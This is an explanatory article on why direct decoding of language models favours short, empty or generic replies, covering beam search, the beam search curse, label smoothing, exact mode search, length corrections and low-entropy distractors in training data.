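# Why direct decoding of language models favours short, generic replies, and how mutual-information and noisy-channel rescoring try to correct it

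## How a language model chooses a reply

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Given a message, it can assign a probability to any possible reply, and the obvious way to build a chatbot from it is to return the most probable one. That reply is often too short, sometimes even empty, or so generic that it would fit almost any message. Since about 2015, researchers on chatbots and machine translation have studied why this happens and whether other ways of scoring replies work better.

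*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of generic replies from a chatbot trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For "What is your name?", the three top-ranked replies were "I don't know.", "I don't know!" and "I don't know, sir.", while "My name is Robert." ranked far lower. For "How old are you?", "I don't know." again ranked first, ahead of "I'm fine.", and "Twenty-five." came far below both. The chatbot was a sequence-to-sequence model, a network that reads one string of words and writes another, and it was far smaller than the models in use in 2026. It still illustrates the problem clearly, because each list included a usable answer that the scoring rule put near the bottom.

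### The probability of a whole reply

A language model handles text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the vocabulary's size between ten thousand and a hundred thousand. At each step the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token that could come next. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, give an example with a vocabulary of only four words, in which the model continues "So long and thanks for". Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

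The model outputs this whole set of probabilities, not a single word. Aboulalaâ warns against describing a language model as predicting the next best word, because picking a word from the probabilities is a separate decision with its own aims. Repeating that decision until the reply is complete is called decoding.

Next-token probabilities are enough to give the probability of a complete reply. Write x for the message and y for a reply made of the tokens y₁, y₂, … y_T. The chain rule of probability then gives

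p(y|x) = p(y₁|x) × p(y₂|x, y₁) × … × p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

Each factor is the probability of one token given the message and the reply so far, and the rule is exact. A model that gives p(y|x) is called a direct model because it runs in the natural direction, from message to reply.

The last token, y_T, is a special end token. It is part of the vocabulary and has some probability at every step, and the reply ends when it is chosen. The reply's length is therefore not fixed in advance, and if the end token is chosen first, the reply is empty. The end token's probability also counts towards the product, so the probability of "I don't know." as a complete reply includes the probability of stopping there.

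Products of many numbers below one soon become tiny, so programs add logarithms instead:

log p(y|x) = log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T|x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

The logarithm of a probability is zero or negative, and the reply with the score closest to zero ranks first. The 2015 rankings averaged these logarithms over the tokens of each reply. As an answer to "What is your name?", "I don't know." scored −0.91 and "My name is Robert." scored −1.55, which correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.40 and 0.21. For "How old are you?" the gap was wider, with −0.79 for "I don't know." and −1.64 for "Twenty-five."

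### One message, different replies

*Machine Translation*, another chapter of the same textbook, has a small made-up example. The vocabulary consists of "yes", "ok" and the end token, and replies have at most two words. Suppose the message is "Can you come at six?" The first token is "yes" with probability 0.5, "ok" with 0.4, and the end token with 0.1. After "yes", the probabilities are 0.4 for another "yes", 0.3 for "ok" and 0.3 for the end token. After "ok", they are 0.7 for another "ok", 0.2 for "yes" and 0.1 for the end token. There are seven possible replies, counting the empty one.

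| Reply | Product | Probability | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ok ok | 0.4 × 0.7 × 1.0 | 0.28 | −1.27 |
| yes yes | 0.5 × 0.4 × 1.0 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| yes | 0.5 × 0.3 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| yes ok | 0.5 × 0.3 × 1.0 | 0.15 | −1.90 |
| (empty) | 0.1 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| ok yes | 0.4 × 0.2 × 1.0 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| ok | 0.4 × 0.1 | 0.04 | −3.22 |

Greedy choice takes the most probable token at each step. Here it takes "yes", then "yes" again, then the end token, and returns "yes yes", which has a probability of 0.20. The mode, meaning the most probable complete reply, is "ok ok" at 0.28. Greedy choice misses it because "yes" is more probable than "ok" as the first token. The probability after "yes" is then spread over three continuations, while most of the probability after "ok" goes to one.

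Beam search keeps the k most probable partial replies at each step. With k = 2, it keeps "yes" and "ok" after the first token and drops the empty reply. It then extends each of the two in every possible way, which gives six strings, and keeps the best two, "ok ok" and "yes yes". Both end on the next step, and beam search returns "ok ok". With k = 1, beam search is the same as greedy choice. A wider beam usually finds a more probable reply, but if the most probable reply starts with a token outside the best k, beam search drops it at the first step. Checking every reply is infeasible at a realistic size, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens.

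Greedy choice and beam search are both forms of direct decoding, which chooses a reply using only the direct model's probabilities. Sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability and adds it to the reply, until it draws the end token. Over many runs, each reply in the table appears in proportion to its probability, so "ok ok" comes up 28 times in 100 and an empty reply 10 times in 100.

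A random draw almost never produces the mode when the reply is long. If the top token has a probability of 0.45 at every step, the chance of drawing the top token at all of the first ten steps is 0.45¹⁰, or about one in 2,900. In their survey of text generation methods, *From Decoding to Meta-Generation*, Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues (2024) give the example of a coin that comes up heads 51 per cent of the time. The single most probable result of 100 flips is 100 heads, but anyone who saw it would suspect a trick.

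Plain sampling sometimes draws a very unlikely token, and every later token then has to follow from it. If implausible tokens together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, as Aboulalaâ supposes, a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one. Practitioners therefore adjust the probabilities before drawing. One adjustment, temperature, divides every logit by a number τ, and a τ below 1 widens the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. In the small tree, a τ of 0.5 cuts the empty reply from 10 draws in 100 to about 2 and raises "ok ok" from 28 to about 35. As τ approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy choice, so the reply is "yes yes" again rather than the mode.

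Another adjustment, top-p sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and draws only from those. With p = 0.9, the set at the first step contains only "yes" and "ok". This excludes the end token, so the empty reply cannot occur, even though the model gives it a probability of 0.10.

### Candidate lists, and a second score

Beam search and repeated sampling both produce several complete replies to a message. These replies form a candidate list, called an n-best list in older papers. A system can generate the list with one score and choose the final reply with another, which is known as reranking.

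In the small tree, a beam of two leaves two candidates, "ok ok" and "yes yes". The first has the higher probability under the direct model, but another score, such as one that favours an unmistakable yes, could rank the second higher. Reranking can only choose from these candidates, so it could not pick plain "yes", which the search had already discarded.

This is why Li and colleagues made their lists so long. They kept 200 unfinished replies at every step, up to a limit of 20 tokens. Whenever a reply reached its end token, they moved it to the candidate list and replaced it with another unfinished one. The textbook version of beam search shrinks the beam by one each time a reply finishes, so a beam of size k ends with k candidates. With Li and colleagues' 2015 procedure, even a beam of 20 gave 173 candidates on average. "My name is Robert." was on such a list, and the study tested whether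 a mutual-information score could bring replies like it to the top.

Other scores are also used to choose a reply. Minimum Bayes risk decoding returns the candidate most similar to all the others, regardless of its own probability. As few as 32 or 64 samples can be enough. *Machine Translation* describes this method as sometimes better than beam search. Best-of-N draws N replies and returns the one that a separate scoring model rates highest.

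The decoding method now varies roughly by task. Jurafsky and Martin call sampling the most common way of decoding large language models. Aboulalaâ reports that conversational systems had largely abandoned beam search by 2026 and that deployed ones use top-p by default, while Welleck and colleagues note that OpenAI's API doesn't offer beam search. Translation systems still use beam search, generally with a beam width of 5 to 10. In *Beyond Tokens*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) attribute this difference to beam search suiting tasks where the length of a good output is fairly predictable, which it isn't in dialogue.

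Sources differ on how widely greedy choice is used. Jurafsky and Martin say that practitioners don't use it with large language models because the text comes out generic and repetitive. Both surveys describe it as widely used, and cite Google's report on its Gemini models. The two statements may refer to different uses, since a repeatable answer is convenient for testing a model but dull in a conversation. The models have also changed, because developers now give chat models preference training, which uses judgments of which replies are better.

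To compare two scores for choosing replies, researchers need a measure independent of both, and in this literature they have usually used BLEU. BLEU measures how many of an output's word sequences, one to four words long, also occur in a human-written reference, and it penalizes outputs shorter than the reference. This works tolerably for translation, where good versions of a sentence overlap, but when many replies are acceptable, a good one may share no words with the reference and score close to zero.

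BLEU gives "Thirty." no credit if the reference answer to "How old are you?" is "Twenty-five." In *Why Do Neural Dialog Systems Generate Short and Meaningless Replies?*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2017) trained the same network design on film dialogue and on English-to-German translation, and measured a BLEU of 1.84 for dialogue and 27.2 for translation. BLEU's weakness can't account for the whole gap, since the translation model also had far more training examples (5.8 million against 221,000). Using several reference replies per message reduces the problem. Li and colleagues had several per message for their Twitter test but only one per message for film dialogue, and they gave that as the main reason every system scored lower on films.

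### Too short and too generic

Short replies and generic replies have different causes, but they are easy to confuse because dialogue models of that period produced both. In the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the translations were 99 per cent as long as the human references, while the dialogue replies were 81 per cent as long, averaging 11.7 words against 14.4. The dialogue replies also used more common words than the human ones did.

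Direct decoding favours short replies because, by the chain rule, each further token multiplies the reply's probability by a number that is at most one, so the probability can fall as the reply grows but never rise. It favours generic replies because specific answers have to share the probability. There are thousands of possible names, so each specific answer to "What is your name?" gets only a small share, whereas "I don't know." fits that question and many others. The phrase was also common in the training data, appearing in 0.45 per cent of the subtitle sentences.

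The 2015 rankings separate the preference for generic replies from the preference for short ones fairly well. Their scores were averages per token, so a short reply gained nothing from having fewer factors to multiply, but "I don't know." still came first, ahead of the shorter "Five." A translation system that stops halfway through a sentence has the opposite problem, because every word it produced may be right for that source but there are too few of them. Dividing by length can help with the half-finished translation, but the chatbot's scores had already been divided by length.

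## Why the most probable output is often too short

Each added token lowers the total probability of an output, since the softmax function never gives any token a probability of exactly one. For example, an output of two tokens, including the end token, with a probability of 0.3 each has a total probability of 0.3² = 0.09, while an output of ten tokens with a probability of 0.7 each has a total probability of 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028. Direct decoding returns the short output, even though each token in the long one is more than twice as probable.

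A short output has fewer probabilities multiplied together, but this wouldn't matter much in a model that had learned perfectly. Human translators don't stop after two words of a ten-word sentence, so such a model would give almost no probability to stopping there, and the short output would be less probable than a full translation. Sountsov and Sarawagi (2016), in *Length bias in Encoder Decoder Models and a Case for Global Conditioning*, accept that a model with unlimited data and capacity would represent all lengths faithfully. Most explanations of why real models give early stopping too much probability come from work on translation and chat systems of 2016 to 2022, which were far smaller than the language models of 2026.

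### The end token's budget

In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) attribute overly short outputs to label bias, a weakness of models that build an output one token at a time. If such a model gives too much probability to the beginning of an output, it can't reduce that probability later, because the probabilities of all possible continuations must add up to one.

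"Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation" gives the example of a toy model that translates French word by word. The French "un" could become "a" or "an", so the model gives each some probability, say 0.6 and 0.4. The next word is "hélicoptère". After "a", it could become "helicopter", "chopper" or "whirlybird", and if these share the 0.6 equally, each ends up with 0.2. After "an", the only option is "autogyro", so "an autogyro" keeps the whole 0.4 and is the most probable output.

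Nothing can follow the end token, so an output that stops early keeps the probability it had when it stopped. If the output continues instead, the probability of the text so far is divided among the possible next words at each step.

Murray and Chiang describe the problem as a budget. In one of their examples, the correct translation was "The British women won Olympic gold in pairs rowing", which their system split into 12 pieces. The empty translation had a log-probability of −10.1, or about 1 chance in 24,000, so any other translation needed a total above −10.1 to beat it. Over 12 pieces and an end token, this requires an average token probability of about 0.46. The correct translation had used up that budget by the third step. To prevent this, the model would have needed to set the end token's probability at the first step according to how improbable the full sentence would be.

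The same choice between stopping and continuing arises at every later position. *Characterizing and addressing the issue of oversmoothing in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) uses the term "premature sequence" for an output that stops partway through a longer one, and notes that only a few such fragments are well-formed text.

### What training fails to separate

Sountsov and Sarawagi encountered this problem in a Google system that suggested chat replies. The system favoured short replies even after training on billions of examples. They begin their explanation with the training objective, which rewards assigning a high probability to each correct token given the correct tokens before it.

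Compare a correct reply of ten tokens with a wrong reply of one token. The correct reply wins only if its log-probability is higher. The difference between the two is the global margin:

global margin = [log p(first correct token) − log p(wrong token)] + log p(second correct token) + … + log p(tenth correct token).

The part in brackets is the local margin, the only part that compares the two replies. Once the margin is comfortably positive, raising it further barely improves the training score, so training leaves it at a modest value. The remaining terms are all negative, and a longer reply has more of them.

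Suppose a correct reply has ten tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.8 and each of the other nine 0.75. The whole reply then has a probability of about 0.06, so a short wrong reply with a probability of 0.1 is more probable, even though the correct token was the most probable at every step. In log terms, the correct reply is ahead by log 8, or 2.08, at the first token (the local margin), but the other nine tokens add −2.59, which leaves a margin of −0.51 over the whole reply (the global margin). Conversation makes this worse, because the many good answers to a message such as "How are you?" have to share the probability.

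Sountsov and Sarawagi tested the argument on artificial data in which the best correct sequence had a probability of 0.54 at any length and the one-token wrong sequence had 0.40. A model trained token by token learned the right margin between the two when it was trained without regularisation, a penalty on large parameter values that helps prevent a model from memorising its examples. With a moderate penalty, the model could not separate the correct sequence from the wrong one when the correct one had more than two tokens.

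They then trained models on film subtitles and Reddit comments and had them choose among 100,000 common replies. In 21 per cent of the wrong choices on subtitles and 27 per cent on Reddit, the model gave the correct reply a higher probability at the token where the two replies diverged, but the wrong reply a higher total probability. Better search would have helped little, since the correct reply scored lower than the chosen one in more than 98 per cent of the errors.

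The two papers disagree about whether to call this label bias. Sountsov and Sarawagi argue that the classic proof of label bias applies only to models that receive the input piece by piece, whereas a translation model or chatbot processes all of it first. Murray and Chiang reply that a model with the full input can still assign the wrong probability to the beginning of an output, and they expect this to happen more often with less training data. Their Russian–English results only partly support this. Widening the beam from 10 to 150 lowered BLEU by 2.4 points with all the training data, 3.6 with half of it and 1.9 with a tenth.

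### Why a wider beam gives shorter output

A narrow beam hides this problem. In the rowing example, the empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so any beam narrower than 622 dropped it immediately. A beam of 1,000 kept it, and it then outscored the correct translation. Murray and Chiang measured the effect across a Russian–English test set using the length ratio, which is the output's length divided by the human reference's length.

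| Beam width | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.9 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 23.8 | 0.86 |
| 150 | 22.5 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 3.7 | 0.31 |

At a beam width of 1,000, 37.3 per cent of the translations were empty. Researchers call this the beam search curse, because the output gets worse as the search improves.

Widening the beam hurts long outputs most. On sentences of up to ten words, Murray and Chiang's system lost less than 2 BLEU points when the beam width increased from 10 to 1,000. Sountsov and Sarawagi found the same pattern in dialogue. A wider beam improved accuracy when the correct reply was very short, but for replies of more than four tokens, accuracy fell once the beam was wider than one on Reddit data and wider than five on subtitles.

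The size of the effect also varies between languages. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) translated 200 test sentences in each of four directions with a beam of 512. About 52 per cent of the translations were empty both from German to English and from English to German, even though none of the training pairs for these languages had an empty side. The figure was 3 per cent from Japanese to Chinese and 1 per cent from Chinese to Japanese.

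### Label smoothing and the shared end token

Shi and colleagues found two causes, one of which is label smoothing, a common training technique. Ordinarily, the training target at each step gives the correct token a probability of 1 and every other token 0. Label smoothing lowers the 1 to about 0.9 and spreads the remaining 0.1 evenly over the vocabulary. This discourages overconfidence and often improves translation slightly.

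Label smoothing also adds a length penalty. *The Implicit Length Bias of Label Smoothing on Beam Search Decoding* (Liang, Wang and Cao, 2022) showed that, with a smoothing weight of 0.1, a model that fits the smoothed targets perfectly multiplies the probability of each likely token by about 0.9. This subtracts about 0.105 per token from the output's log-probability, so an output of 20 tokens has about an eighth of the probability it would have without smoothing. Smoothing also gives the end token a probability of at least 0.1/32,000 at the first step, for a vocabulary of 32,000. Since 0.9¹²¹ is smaller than that, such a model would rank an empty translation above any translation of 121 tokens or more, however good.

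Measurements on real models show the penalty at ordinary lengths. In Shi and colleagues' German-to-English system, the correct translation had an average log-probability of −0.40 per token without smoothing and −0.51 with it. A translation of 20 tokens would therefore total −8.0 without smoothing and −10.2 with it. The empty translation scored −8.94 and −9.41 respectively. Smoothing thus made the full translation less probable than the empty one, even though it also slightly lowered the probability of the empty translation.

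But smoothing is only part of the cause, because 43 per cent of the German-to-English translations were empty even without it. Shi and colleagues also attribute the problem to ending every sentence, long or short, with the same token. The network has a single stored representation of this token, but has to make it nearly certain at the right position and nearly impossible everywhere else. The token therefore gets some probability at positions where no training sentence ended, including the first.

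If this is right, the leak should be larger when the length of a translation is harder to predict. It was larger for English to German than for Japanese to Chinese, where source length predicts target length much better. Shi and colleagues then made length more predictable by removing English–German training pairs with unusual lengths. Keeping only the most frequent 75 per cent of target lengths for each source length cut empty translations from 42.5 to 20 per cent, and keeping only the most frequent 50 per cent cut them to 1 per cent.

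They also gave each length its own end token, 512 in all, so a seven-token sentence always ended with the token for seven. Empty German-to-English translations fell from 52.5 to 2.5 per cent. The length ratio rose from 0.26 to 0.74, so the output was still about a quarter too short. They had switched off smoothing for the new tokens, but that can explain little of the change, because the unsmoothed model also produced many empty translations.

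Liang and colleagues instead corrected the probabilities during decoding. They subtracted a small constant from every token's probability, set any negative results to zero and rescaled the rest. For English-to-Chinese translation with a beam of 200, this raised BLEU from 23.7 to 26.5, still below the 29.5 that the uncorrected model reached with a beam of 4. The best constant was far larger than the constant that exactly undoes smoothing, so it was probably offsetting other errors too.

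Peters and Martins (2021), in *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space*, replaced the softmax with entmax, which can give a token a probability of exactly zero. Models trained with entmax rarely gave the empty translation any probability, and beam search can't select an output with zero probability, whatever the beam width.

### Finding the mode by exact search

Even a beam of 1,000 examines a tiny part of the possible outputs, so beam experiments can't show what the most probable output is. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) found it exactly in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. They couldn't check every possible translation, so they used the fact that adding a token always lowers the score to rule out nearly all of them without checking them individually.

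1. Run ordinary beam search and record the score of its output as the score to beat.
2. Build translations depth-first, meaning that the search follows one partial translation as far as it can before going back to try another. At each step, try the end token before any other token.
3. If a partial translation falls below the score to beat, discard it and everything that could follow from it, since no continuation can raise its score again.
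4. If a complete translation beats the current best, its score becomes the new score to beat.
5. When there is nothing left to try, the current best translation is the mode.

The small "yes" and "ok" tree from the previous section shows how this works. Greedy choice found "yes yes" with a probability of 0.20, so the search starts with that as its best score. It discards the empty reply, which has 0.10. It continues from "yes", which has 0.5, but stopping there or adding "ok" gives only 0.15, and "yes yes" only equals the current best. It then continues from "ok", which has 0.4. Stopping there gives 0.04, "ok ok" gives 0.28 and becomes the new best, and "ok yes" gives 0.08. No options remain, so "ok ok" is the mode.

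Stahlberg and Byrne ran their experiment on 2,169 English–German news sentences, using a Transformer, the network design that most later language models also use. They count a search error when the decoder fails to find the most probable translation of a sentence.

| Method | BLEU | Length ratio | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy choice | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
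| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences, and for nearly all those with more than 40 tokens. Beam search with a beam of 10 seemed to work well only because it missed the most probable translation more than half the time. Even a beam of 100, which was ten times slower, missed it for 53.6 per cent of sentences.

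With two older network designs, the most probable output was also empty for 47.7 and 41.2 per cent of the sentences. With a larger, carefully tuned Transformer, which scored 31.7 BLEU with beam search, it was empty for 25.8 per cent. Better models therefore seem to have this problem less often, although the rate is still high for a system built for competition. Stahlberg and Byrne also mention noisy training data as a possible contributor.

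### Correcting the score for length

The simplest remedy is to forbid very short output. Others change the score. Write T for the number of tokens in the output y.

- **Minimum length:** allow only outputs with T ≥ m × (length of the source), for some fraction m.
- **Length normalisation:** score = log p(y|x) / T.
- **Google's variant:** score = log p(y|x) / ((5 + T)/6)^α, where a larger α favours longer output more strongly and α = 0 changes nothing.
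- **Word reward:** score = log p(y|x) + rT, where r is a fixed bonus for each token.

All three changes of score reverse the ranking in the example at the start of this section.

| Score | Two tokens at 0.3 | Ten tokens at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −2.41 | −3.57 |
| Length normalisation | −1.20 | −0.36 |
| Google's variant, α = 1 | −2.06 | −1.43 |
| Word reward, r = 0.2 | −2.01 | −1.57 |

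A minimum length works less well. If the source has ten tokens and the output must be at least m = 0.25 times as long, the rule excludes the two-token output, but a three-token output with a probability of 0.31 per token has a total probability of 0.030, still higher than that of the long one. Stahlberg and Byrne found this when they ran exact search with m = 0.25 on the 73 per cent of sentences for which it finished in time. The empty translations disappeared, but many outputs were only 0.3 to 0.5 times as long as the source.

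Length normalisation can also favour outputs that are too long. Ten tokens with probability 0.31 each have a slightly higher average score than two tokens with probability 0.30 each, although the longer output is about 11,000 times less probable. Sountsov and Sarawagi found that dividing by length produced longer chat replies but reduced accuracy when the correct reply was short.

Word rewards were used before neural translation. Statistical systems of the 1990s and 2000s had other safeguards, such as a rule that translation could stop only after every phrase of the source had been covered, but Shi and colleagues note that they still needed a bonus per word. Murray and Chiang tuned the reward, r, automatically. They started with r at 0.2 and translated a small development set, then raised r if the output was shorter than the references, lowered it if the output was longer, and repeated.

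With the tuned reward, the Russian–English system scored 26.5 BLEU at a beam width of 10 and 25.7 at 1,000, where the uncorrected system had fallen to 3.7. Plain length normalisation did almost as well, with 26.2 and 25.3. The best reward, r, depended on the beam width and the languages, ranging from about 0.35 for English to French to 1.20 for French to English, so a value tuned for one system can't simply be reused in another. For English to French with a beam width of 10, both corrections gave slightly lower BLEU than the uncorrected score.

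### Exact search with length normalisation

Stahlberg and Byrne asked whether length normalisation repairs the model or only hides the problem. Their pruning rule does not work directly on normalised scores, because an average can rise as an output grows. So they kept a separate score to beat for each possible length, up to 1.2 times the source length. They set the starting values from the average score of the beam search output. The search took so long that they could report results for only 48.3 per cent of the test sentences.

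| Method, on those sentences | BLEU | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Beam of 10, no correction | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact search, no correction | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Beam of 10, length normalisation | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact search, length normalisation | 36.4 | 1.03 |
| Exact search, forced to the reference length | 37.9 | 1.01 |

Length normalisation corrected the output lengths, but exact search with it still scored 0.6 points below an ordinary beam search of width 10 without it. Stahlberg and Byrne conclude that normalisation steers the search towards outputs of roughly the right length but doesn't fix the underlying fault in the model. They add that it has no justification in probability theory and often works for only one beam width unless it is retuned.

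That second complaint doesn't fit their own table well, because the normalised scores hardly changed between a beam of 10 and exact search. Murray and Chiang's results were similarly steady between beams of 10 and 150. The 0.6-point gap is also small, and it comes from the half of the test set on which exact search was feasible. On that half, the most probable output without correction was much less short than on the full set.

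The last row is probably the most informative. When the search was given the correct length, the most probable translation was better than anything beam search found. The model's probabilities were a good guide among translations of the same length, but not between translations of different lengths. Normalisation partly corrects this with a rule that ignores the sentence itself, which explains why it helps so much but still leaves translations too short.

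### Large language models as translators

*Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) still lists length bias and the beam search curse among the known limits of beam search, but the papers it cites for both date from 2017 to 2019. The most probable output can still be empty in large language models, at least general-purpose ones. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) found this for 70.7 per cent of prompts with LLaMA 7B. Practitioners rarely search widely enough to find such outputs. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, recommends beam widths of only 2 to 5.

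Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, compared beam widths of 1, 3, 5 and 7. They used NLLB-200, a translation model for about 200 languages, and Tower+ 9B, a large language model with extra training for translation. When NLLB-200 translated from English into 124 languages, roughly half benefited from a beam width of 7. The wider beam found more probable output in every language pair, but that output wasn't reliably better. For Tower+, the gains in probability were largest in languages it doesn't officially support. The study measured quality and probability but not length, and a beam width of 7 is far too narrow to reveal the failures that appeared at 150 or 1,000 in the older systems.

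There is better evidence that probability remains a poor guide to quality. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter version of Tower. A beam of 5 did worse than drawing ten samples and keeping the one that a separate quality model rated highest. They then trained the model on about 2,000 English sentences per language to make its log-probabilities for different translations rise and fall with their quality ratings. After that, a beam of 5 matched the best of 100 samples, and human judges of 200 English–Chinese translations preferred the retrained model in 106 cases and the original in 32. The training corrects the model's own ranking of translations, as Stahlberg and Byrne wanted, but Wu and colleagues didn't test whether length was part of the problem.

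A wider beam can also hurt for reasons unrelated to length. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) reports results on reasoning problems where the search scored partial answers by perplexity, which averages over tokens and so already adjusts for length. Widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for a Llama model and 3.9 for a Mistral model, and made no difference for a Qwen model. When a trained reward model scored the partial answers instead, the same change raised accuracy for all three.

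Studies that measure output length often find it short. In *Bridging Scientific Heritage* (2026), on translation between Arabic and Russian, the references averaged 9.0 tokens. Translations by a fine-tuned Qwen large language model with 7 billion parameters averaged 5.9, against 6.7 for mT5, an older general-purpose multilingual model, and 6.9 for a version of NLLB. Such averages can't separate the effect of decoding from that of the training data. *Prompting LLMs* (2025) likewise reports length ratios below 1.0 for Llama and Gemma models that translated without examples. It also found that putting short example translations in the prompt made the output shorter, a kind of control that the older systems didn't have.

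A wider beam sometimes lengthens output, the reverse of its usual effect. *Unfragmenting Nawatl NMT* (2026) describes a translation system for a variety of Nawatl, an indigenous language of Mexico, that cut some single words off in the middle. With a beam of 4, the search had stopped at a highly probable fragment. Widening the beam to 8 removed the cut-offs in the test set, because the complete word stayed in the beam long enough for its score to exceed the fragment's. These inputs were short, and Sountsov and Sarawagi had also found that a wider beam helped when the correct reply was very short.

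Replacing probability with a learned quality score doesn't remove length bias either. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, collected 1,759 pairs of translations of different lengths that two professional annotators had rated equally good. An unbiased score would favour the shorter translation half the time. MetricX-24, a widely used learned score, favoured the shorter one in 56.4 per cent of cases for translations out of English and 51.9 per cent for translations into it. CometKiwi, from the same family of scores that Wu and colleagues used to pick samples, was nearly neutral out of English but favoured the shorter translation 60.4 per cent of the time into it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model used as a judge, had the opposite bias, favouring the shorter one only about 41 per cent of the time.

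## Why the most probable reply is often a generic one

Correcting for length is not enough to prevent generic replies, because it can't change the order of two replies of the same length, and a generic reply can be as long as a specific one. In the 2015 rankings by Li and colleagues, "I don't know." came first even though the scores were averaged per token.

### How good replies split the probability

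Suppose a message has 1,000 good specific replies, all equally probable, with a combined probability of 99 per cent, and "I don't know" has the other 1 per cent. Each specific reply has a probability of 0.099 per cent, so "I don't know" is the most probable single reply, about ten times as probable as any other. Random sampling from the same model would still give a specific reply 99 per cent of the time.

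If the message were more open and had 10,000 good replies, "I don't know" would still have a probability of 1 per cent, but it would be a hundred times as probable as any of them. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, is log N for N equally probable outputs, or about 6.9 for 1,000 replies. A single output with probability p is more probable than any of them if −log p is less than log N. For "I don't know", −log p is 4.6.

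The most probable output can be bland even when every possible output is good. Davis Yoshida's thesis, *Making the Most of your Model*, gives the example of four-word sentences such as "Joe eats delicious toast". Each of the four positions has one common word with a probability of 10 per cent and 90 rare words with 1 per cent each. The most probable sentence uses all four common words and has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A randomly drawn sentence has about a 66 per cent chance of containing no common word, but that probability is spread over some 66 million sentences, each with a probability of 1 in 100 million. A perfect model of these sentences would therefore give the blandest one the highest probability.

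Yoshida adds that bland wording may suit a technical manual but not a novel. The bland sentence would also get the highest average BLEU score against references drawn at random from this set, because it shares the most words with them.

### When a perfectly trained model has a bad mode

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, applied the same reasoning to errors in training data. (MAP, for "maximum a posteriori", is the technical name for choosing the mode.) Suppose an input has N good outputs, all equally probable, and a fraction ε of the training examples has one of M bad outputs instead, picked at random. A perfectly trained model reproduces these proportions. Each good output then has a probability of (1 − ε)/N and each bad one ε/M, so a bad output is the mode when

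ε/M > (1 − ε)/N, which rearranges to ε > 1/(1 + N/M).

If a short sentence has 20 equally likely good translations and 10 equally likely bad outputs, the most probable output is a good translation as long as ε, the share of bad examples, stays below one third. If a quarter of the examples were bad, for instance, each good translation would have a probability of 3.75 per cent and each bad output 2.5 per cent.

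An author could write the abstract of a scientific paper in, say, 2¹⁰⁰ good ways. With the same 10 bad outputs, the noise rate has to stay below 7.9 × 10⁻³⁰ for the most probable output to be a good one. If one training example in a trillion were bad, a bad output would be the most probable, even though sampling from the model would produce a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

Yoshida and colleagues call such outputs low-entropy distractors. These distractors take few distinct forms, so each form gets a large share of the probability that goes to noise. The empty string is the extreme case, with only one form. In the chat example, with 1,000 good replies and one distractor, the threshold is about 0.1 per cent, and the probability of "I don't know" is ten times that. But people do say "I don't know", so it isn't noise, and cleaning it out of the data would mean deleting legitimate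 replies.

Real training data contain low-entropy noise. Yoshida's thesis examines the German–English part of Europarl, a collection of European Parliament texts often used to train translation systems. In about 0.39 per cent of its 1.9 million pairs, the German side has text but the English side is empty, which makes the empty string the most common English "text" in the set. An output with that probability is the most probable one whenever a good translation involves more than about eight two-way choices, since 2⁸ is 256 and 0.39 per cent is about 1 in 256. A 500-character translation with just one two-way choice per 25 characters has about a million versions.

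Copying is another example. The thesis cites a 2018 experiment in which Ott and colleagues added training pairs whose "translation" was a copy of the source sentence. With 1 per cent of such pairs, BLEU fell by 3.3 points at a beam width of 20. With 10 per cent, every search method except greedy search lost more than half its BLEU score. Length normalisation wouldn't help, because a copy of the source is about as long as a real translation.

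### The modes of real models

Yoshida and colleagues then found the actual modes of five models, using Stahlberg and Byrne's exact search, modified to use less memory so that it could handle models of 7 billion parameters. LLaMA-7B is a general-purpose model, and Alpaca and Guanaco are versions of it trained further to follow instructions or hold conversations.

| Model and task | Inputs | Mode is empty | Average probability of the empty output |
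|---|---|---|---|
| MarianMT, Chinese to English | 2,002 | 57.7% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| GPT-2, last sentence of a short story | 1,571 | 28.7% | about 1 in 2,200 |
| LLaMA-7B, instructions | 1,000 | 70.7% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| Alpaca, instructions | 1,000 | 16.0% | about 1 in 55,000 |
| Guanaco, instructions | 1,000 | 7.7% | about 1 in 400,000 |

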